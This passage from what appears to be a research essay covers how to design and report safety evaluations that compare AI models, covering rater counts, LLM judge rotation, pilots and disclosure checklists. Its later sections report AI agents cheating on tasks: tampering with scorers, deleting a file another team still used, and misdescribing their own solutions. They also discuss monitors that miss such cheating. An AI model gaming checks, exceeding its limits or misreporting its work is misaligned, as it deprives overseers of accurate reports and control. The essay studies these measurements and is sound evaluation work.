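| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |

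Total variation compares the whole spread of opinion on an item, such as 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe", with the spread a model predicts. A single rating can only show 0% or 100%, so this metric needs many ratings per item. Metrics based on average scores can need them too. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten responses per item were not enough for many common metrics. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) reports that with 1,000 items, detecting a difference in mean absolute error took at least 25 raters. That metric measures how far a model's score for each item is from the human average. Noise in the human average increases this distance whether it moves the average up or down, so it doesn't cancel across items.

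The two "models" in these simulations are labellers. One labels items as people do and the other adds random noise, and the simulations test whether the first matches people better, which is like choosing between two LLM judges. A safety effect is instead usually a difference between two average flag rates, where errors on individual responses do cancel, so it is closer to the translation study.

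The simulations also understate the risk of using very few items. With a budget of 500 ratings, collecting 80 per item leaves about six conversations. Six can be enough in *Forest vs Tree* because the simulator adds the same proportion of noise to the second model's labels on every item, but real models differ a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others. With the model×prompt component of 0.04, six prompts would give a standard error of at least 11.5 points, however many people rated each response.

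Several ratings per response are still worth paying for when the result depends on the spread of opinion. One rating per response isn't enough to estimate the share of responses that at least a fifth of users would find unsafe, to take a majority vote, or to separate borderline responses from clearly unsafe ones.

### Keeping track of who rated what

*Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice one strict rater may judge hundreds of items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this by resampling real ratings in three ways:

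- Tracked: draw a random set of conversations and a random set of raters, then use those raters' verdicts on every conversation. If the draw includes a strict rater, that rater is strict throughout.
- Untracked: draw a new set of raters for each conversation, so that strict and lenient raters average out across conversations.
- Batched: draw whole batches of comments that the same people rated, then draw comments and raters within each batch.

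The first method works for DICES because every rater judged every conversation. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation tracked raters and 0.019 when it didn't. For the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the budget needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 untracked ratings to 2,500 batched ones. The researchers tried only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be from twofold to tenfold.

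The simulated difference was also large, because 30% of the worse model's labels were randomly disturbed. When 20% were disturbed, the difference in accuracy on DICES never reached significance with tracked raters, even with 50,000 ratings, while 25,000 were enough without tracking.

A safety comparison may lose less than this if the same raters score every model, because the simulation appears to draw separate raters for each model, so differences in rater severity don't cancel. The study still shows why an evaluator should store the rater's identity with every rating. Without it, nobody can calculate the model×rater component or check whether one rater produced the effect.

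### Rotating LLM judges

Evaluators can also divide prompts among several LLM judges. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed rotation in which the first judge scores the first answer, the second judge scores the second, and so on, starting again after the last judge. The evaluator shuffles the prompts first, since otherwise one judge might get all the questions on one subject. Rotation needs no more judge calls than using one judge throughout.

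The test used five models, which also served as the judges, on MT-Bench and on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental health conversations. Each ranking used five judge calls per prompt, and the table shows how often the top model on MT-Bench differed from the full panel's choice.

| How judges score the answers | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
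| All five judges score each answer | 27% |
| Rotation | 20% |

Having all five judges score the same answer did worse than rotation because the budget covered fewer answers. Raising the budget to 50 calls per prompt cut the rate to 0.2% with rotation but left it at about 50% with one judge. These percentages overstate the problem because the top two models were almost tied, at 8.75 and 8.72 out of 10. On MindEval, where the leader was half a point ahead, using one judge produced a different top model 20% of the time, and the other three methods never did.

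Zhu and colleagues also report that when one judge scores one answer per prompt, differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score. This figure applies to each model's own score, not to the differences between models' scores.

The published averages make it possible to separate the two parts. About 61% of the variance between judges on MT-Bench, and 54% on MindEval, comes from severity that applies to all five models and cancels in a comparison. The rest comes from judges treating models differently, and it can be large:

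| Judge | Gemini's lead over Qwen, MT-Bench (1–10) | Claude's lead over GPT, MindEval (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.11 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.72 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.69 | 1.45 |

The 94% figure overstates the problem for comparisons, but with a single judge, Gemini's measured lead over Qwen could still be almost anything from zero to 2.7 points.

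Rotation recovers the average opinion of these five judges, so it treats them as fixed. For a claim about LLM judges in general, the error variance still includes the model×rater variance, which reflects judges' leanings toward particular models, divided by the number of judges. If those leanings were as strongly correlated as the errors of Kohli's judges, five judges would be only about as informative as two independent ones.

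Mixing strong and weak judges may help. On safety data, Hossain and colleagues found that six frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding five small open-weight judges raised the equivalent number to 3.1 and increased the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%. On general questions, however, three frontier judges were right more often than the mixed panel, so an evaluator should check accuracy as well as independence.

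### Repeated runs and reworded instructions

With LLM judges, the evaluator can also run a judge several times on each response or reword the judge's instructions. Kishore simulated a study of 120 texts to predict how reliable each text's score would be under different designs.

| LLM judges | Wordings | Runs of each | Calls per text | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 |
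| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | .87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | .93 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 | .94 |

Three judges used once each do better than one judge used five times. In Messing's projections from real safety ratings, adding judges also helped more than adding wordings.

Repeated runs help even less when the aim is to compare two models. They can only reduce the residual, which averaging over hundreds of prompts has already made small. With 500 prompts and one judge, the standard error in the running example is 4.7 points, and removing the residual completely would lower it to 4.4. It is better to use the same calls on new prompts or, once the evaluator runs out of those, on new responses to the old prompts.

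Rewording the instructions takes little work, so Kishore suggests using six to ten versions to estimate how much the wording matters. The evaluator should settle the rubric first and vary only things that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the descriptions. Two experts should then confirm that the versions mean the same thing.

### From a pilot to a design

An evaluator can put these results together in the following order:

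1. Decide the smallest effect that would matter, and whether the claim is about these raters or raters like them.
2. Run a pilot in which several raters judge the same responses from at least two models.
3. Estimate the model×prompt, model×rater and residual components on the scale of the planned effect.
4. Calculate the standard error for several designs and choose the cheapest one that can detect the effect.
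5. Assign prompts to raters at random, with each rater judging both models' responses to a prompt. Add a small anchor set for everyone to rate.
6. Show the responses one at a time in a random order, without model names.

The pilot is the hardest part to do well. Suppose eight raters each judge two models on 50 prompts, which takes 800 ratings. If the true model×rater component is 0.0009, about one pilot in five would give an estimate of zero, and an evaluator who believed it would conclude that one rater is enough. With 200 prompts this would happen only about 3% of the time, but the pilot would need 3,200 ratings, nearly as many as the 4,000 in the main study. Adding two older models to the 50-prompt pilot would take only 1,600 ratings and lower the risk to about 6%, if raters' leanings are about as large for the older models as for the new ones.

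It is therefore safer to plan for more disagreement than the pilot found. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creative language models' drawings are, ran a pilot with 30 drawings and then based its number of raters on the low end of the plausible range for their reliability. It collected 12 ratings of each drawing, while the pilot's best estimate would have called for about seven.

Estimates from another benchmark are a poor substitute for a pilot. In the *CyclicJudge* study, Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but stricter than average on MindEval.

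Radiology again offers a model for the last two steps. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes studies in which radiologists see the images in random order without knowing which patients are ill. When a radiologist reads the same patient's images twice, the readings are often at least a month apart so that memory of the first doesn't influence the second. Safety raters could likewise judge the two models' responses to a prompt in different sessions, as long as each session includes equal numbers of responses from both models.

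Blinding is harder with text than with scans, because a response may name the model that wrote it or have a recognisable style. The evaluator can delete the names and, at the end, ask raters to guess which model wrote each of a few responses. If they usually guess right, the blinding failed. Hiding names does little to stop an LLM judge from preferring its own answers, so a model in the comparison should not be the only judge.

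### When one judge is enough

One judge is enough when the claim is only about that judge, such as a company's own filter. One may also be enough when scoring the outcome requires little judgment, such as checking whether a program ran or a password appeared in the output.

For a broader claim, one judge can be enough if the effect is much larger than any plausible leaning by that judge. With leanings of 3 points and plenty of prompts, the effect must be at least 12 points. In CAREBench's child safety test, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4 is several times that size, but the three models in the middle are so close that ranking them would take many more judges.

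An evaluator can also use one LLM judge if people label a random sample of each model's responses and the analysis uses those labels to correct the judge's verdicts. On average, the correction replaces the judge's leaning with the labellers' leanings. If one person labels the whole sample, the study still has only one rater.

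## What should be reported alongside a safety effect, and what is reported now?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT's default model reduced undesired responses in sensitive mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. This figure is OpenAI's own estimate, based largely on real ChatGPT traffic. Clinicians rated a separate set of responses, and OpenAI also ran automated tests. The announcement gives the figure in the same sentence that mentions the more than 170 mental health experts who helped, so a reader could easily assume that the experts measured it.

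| Area | ChatGPT traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, compared with August's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% fewer | 39% fewer (677 responses) | From 73% to 8%, or 89% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (630 responses) | From 23% to 9%, or 61% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (507 responses) | From 50% to 3%, or 94% fewer |

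The clinicians found smaller reductions than the headline 65–80%, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their results neither confirm nor contradict that figure.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 170 clinicians rated responses. Each did one or more of four jobs, which also included writing ideal responses and giving general advice. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of responses, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. If "fair" refers to the Landis and Koch band for kappa (0.21 to 0.40), the midpoint of 74% agreement implies that the clinicians flagged roughly 20% to 30% of the responses, or 70% to 80%.

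### Why the effect could survive poor agreement

Suppose each clinician is equally accurate on good and bad responses, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians who are each right 85% of the time would agree on about 74% of responses. If they are also equally accurate on both models, the true reduction is larger than the reported one. If they flagged 35% of GPT-4o's responses and 21.4% of the new model's, a 39% reduction, the true rates would be about 29% and 9%, a reduction of nearly 70%.

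Two equally safe models could produce the same result if the clinicians made more errors on one than the other. If 20% of each model's responses were truly undesired, the clinicians would have to wrongly flag roughly 22% of GPT-4o's acceptable responses and only 5% of the new model's. That difference seems unlikely if the same clinicians rated both models without knowing which was which. It is more plausible if stricter clinicians happened to rate more of GPT-4o's responses. OpenAI doesn't report who rated which model, how often the clinicians flagged each one, or whether they agreed with each other equally often about both.

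The automated result for psychosis and mania is even harder to explain by rater error. Clinicians disagreed with one another on 23% to 29% of responses. If the automated grader disagreed with a clinician that often, and each model supplied the same number of responses, the gap it measured between the models could differ from the clinician's by at most twice that rate, or 46 to 58 points. The grader found a gap of 65 points, so at least 7 points would remain. The gap for self-harm and suicide was only 14 points, so a disagreement rate of 7% could in principle account for all of it.

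A large gap on this test can still overstate the improvement in ordinary use. OpenAI built the new tests around cases where its existing models gave poor responses, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. It also used the same written guides to train the new model and to track its performance, so the new model may have learned OpenAI's definition of a good response. A clinician with a different definition might see less improvement.

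### What developers and testers publish now

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports LLM graders' scores for the August and October models in 13 categories. Twelve scores rose, while the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. The addendum gives scores to three decimal places but doesn't include uncertainty intervals, the number of prompts or a comparison of the graders with human raters, so readers can't tell whether the fall is real.

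It is also unclear what the scores measure. In the addendum, the mental health scores of 0.273 and 0.926 are the shares of responses without disallowed content. The announcement gives what appear to be the same results, 27% and 92%, as the shares that comply with OpenAI's desired behaviour. These are different standards, because a response can contain no disallowed content and still be unhelpful to someone in distress.

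In 2026 developers have told readers somewhat more about their graders. Anthropic notes that its grading is conservative, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards. To judge whether a grader treats two models alike, readers also need its rates of false alarms and misses on each model.

Outside testers can compare several companies' models under one procedure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The tracker's main page doesn't give uncertainty intervals for these rates or identify the rater, but it links to a separate methodology page.

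The cheating test that Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Software can often detect tampering, but the other two may require judgment. In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A rater who saw this as carelessness might not call it cheating.

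Faisal reports a cheating rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, but doesn't say which sources of error the interval covers. Gray Swan repeated each variant of its 25 scenarios five times, giving at least 125 runs per model. About 140 independent runs would give an interval of similar width, so variation between runs and scenarios could account for the whole interval, without any added uncertainty from the rater.

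Whether that matters depends on the models being compared. If a rater wrongly flagged 3 or 4 of every 100 honest runs by Opus 5.5 and almost none by GPT-6.2 Astra, those errors would account for the whole gap between the two models. To account for Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% rate in the same way, the rater would have to wrongly flag more than 60% of its honest runs.

Gray Swan measured the same rate, 4.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports different cheating rates for the two models on a benchmark from Goodhart Labs, about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. The tasks and the graders both differ, so the published rates can't show which caused the discrepancy. Each group could find out by running its grader on the other's transcripts.

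peralice also describes how a human check can go wrong. The runs that the grader had flagged for Fable 5.2 looked at first like false positives, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. On closer inspection, the model had misdescribed its own solutions, and the numbers in its code were materially different from the ones it claimed to have used. Someone who stopped at the first reading would have recorded real cheating as grader errors and perhaps made the grader more lenient. An evaluator who reports a grader's error rates should therefore say how carefully people checked its verdicts.

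The same questions apply when developers monitor models in training and deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists such monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an LLM monitor to find cheating in agents' reasoning and actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on cheating that people had found.

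UK AISI tells readers to treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The rates are lower bounds only if few false positives remain. Even then, the difference between two models' rates isn't a lower bound, because the monitor may miss more of one model's cheating than of the other's. People may also find obvious cheating more easily than subtle cheating, which would make the estimate of missed cases too low.

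### Checklists and datasheets

Gaps in reporting extend beyond a few companies. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and called for better probabilistic metrics and more use of measurement theory. Several groups have proposed standard forms for researchers to fill in.

GUIDE-LLM (Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) is a checklist for behavioural and social scientists who use language models. The copy in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers evaluating model output, among other uses, with the relevant parts to be filled in separately for each model. The checklist's 14 core items include the model's identity, its settings, the full prompt and whether it kept earlier requests in memory.

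These details help other researchers repeat a study, but recording them doesn't guarantee that the study can be repeated or that the judge is unbiased. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gives model names and access dates in its completed checklist, but notes that some names may later point to a different model.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) go further in *LLJ Cards*, with 45 questions specifically about LLM judges. They ask whether the evaluator tested the judge's validity and reliability, which models and prompts the evaluator tried, whether the criteria changed after the trials, and why the evaluator ended them. Honest answers to the last three would show whether the evaluator had kept changing the judge until the result looked good.

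The cards also call for results that the evaluator hasn't averaged together. But none of the 45 questions covers the judge's error rates on each model it compares, or whether an interval includes differences between judges, and a safety effect depends most on this information.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each reported property of a judge to a test that the judge could fail. Zhu cites the paper, under an earlier title, as a "psychometric datasheet". Dark current is the signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness. The equivalent for a judge is a preference between two identical answers, where the right verdict is always a tie.

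Usami and colleagues gave two judges pairs of identical answers on 102 items, and neither judge ever preferred one answer to the other, under neutral or strict instructions. But a judge can pass this test by calling every pair a tie, so they also tested whether the judges picked the better of two different answers. Qwen2.5-32B did so 82% of the time with neutral instructions but 59% with strict ones, mainly because it declared many more ties.

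In a further test on 485 items, another judge with strict instructions chose the benchmark's preferred answer 80% of the time, which met the pass mark, but only 38% of the time on questions that tested precise instruction-following. A datasheet with only the overall figure would not have shown the lower score.

Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of a model version, a chat template, a rubric, the settings for generating text, the software that reads the verdict and the system that runs the model, so changing any of these makes a new judge. The software that reads the verdict matters because models don't always follow the required format. One model broke the format rules in 211 of its 612 verdicts. If the software treated unreadable verdicts as "safe", a judge like that could lose about a third of its flags.

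The identical-answer test can't detect a judge that prefers one model's style, because identical answers have the same style. The pass rates also don't transfer to other material, since Usami and colleagues found that one configuration passed on computer code but not on the general benchmark. TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for health research, is a closer precedent for human raters. According to *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), researchers following the guideline should document how people took part in an evaluation, including whether two people labelled the same material.

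### Six disclosures

None of these forms was designed around a difference between two AI models. For a safety effect, an evaluator could report the following.

| Disclosure | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| The raters: for an LLM, its version, instructions, settings and verdict-reading software; for people, their number, training and employer | Drift, a changed rubric, or a judge rating its own model family |
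| Who rated which model, in what order, and whether they knew which model it was | A difference in severity that looks like a difference in safety |
| Each model's flagged rate and number of responses | A large percentage change that represents a small gap |
| False alarms and misses for each model, with the number of human labels and how people made them | Errors that affect one model more than the other |
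| The effect according to each rater, including any judges the evaluator tried and dropped | A rater-by-model interaction, or a judge chosen for its result |
| An interval for the effect, stating whether it covers only these raters or others like them | Too much certainty from too few raters |

Most of this fits in a few lines. Suppose five judges each rate two models on the same 500 prompts, and on average flag model A's responses 6 percentage points more often than model B's. The evaluator could report that the five judges' gaps were 1, 3, 5, 9 and 12 points. With the variance components from the earlier worked example, the 95% interval for the average gap is about 3 to 9 points for these five judges and 0.5 to 11.5 points for judges like them. The report would also need a sentence on the judges' false alarms and misses for each model, since all five judges could make the same mistake.

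The fourth disclosure matters most when the effect is small. For a very large effect, a rough limit on the error rates may be enough, as in the comparison between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Objections

Most of the items in the table are records that an evaluator already has, and adding a second LLM judge is cheap. The error rates are more expensive because they require human labels. UK AISI describes human grading as "expensive and time-consuming", which is why evaluators turned to LLM judges. If a clinician takes five minutes per response, labelling 200 responses from each of two models takes about 33 hours, and twice that if a second clinician labels them too. That is a lot of clinician time for a small academic group, but not for a company that has already recruited 170 clinicians.

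Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold some details. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, and a developer who knew a judge's exact instructions could train a model to satisfy them. However, an evaluator can publish error rates and the effect under each rater without revealing any prompts, and can call human raters "Rater 1" and "Rater 2". The evaluator can also publish a hash of the secret rubric, a short code computed from its text, so that readers can tell when the rubric has changed. An outside auditor could inspect the rubric itself.

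Waiting for more labels can delay a model that might help people in danger. OpenAI released its update on October 3 and published the results on October 27. It would have been wrong to withhold a safer model from users in distress while clinicians labelled more responses. A developer in this position can release the model, publish the effect as provisional, state that nobody has yet checked the grader on the new model, and add the grader's error rates later. The case for releasing first is much weaker when the developer is using the effect to justify releasing a model with dangerous abilities, and the labels should then come before the release.

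Longer reports may also go unread. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing OpenAI's latest system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, tried to skip the parts that "look exactly the way you would expect". Facts about the raters are therefore more useful beside the effect than in an appendix.

An interval that accounts for differences between raters can still give a false impression of precision. If three judges find gaps of 4, 6 and 8 points, a 95% interval based on those gaps runs from about 1 to 11 points, and even that leaves out any bias the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour matched the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same behaviour did not.

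This objection is largely right about small panels of LLM judges. With three judges, an evaluator can just print the three gaps so readers can see how much they vary. If the evaluator gives an interval, they should label it as excluding errors the judges share.
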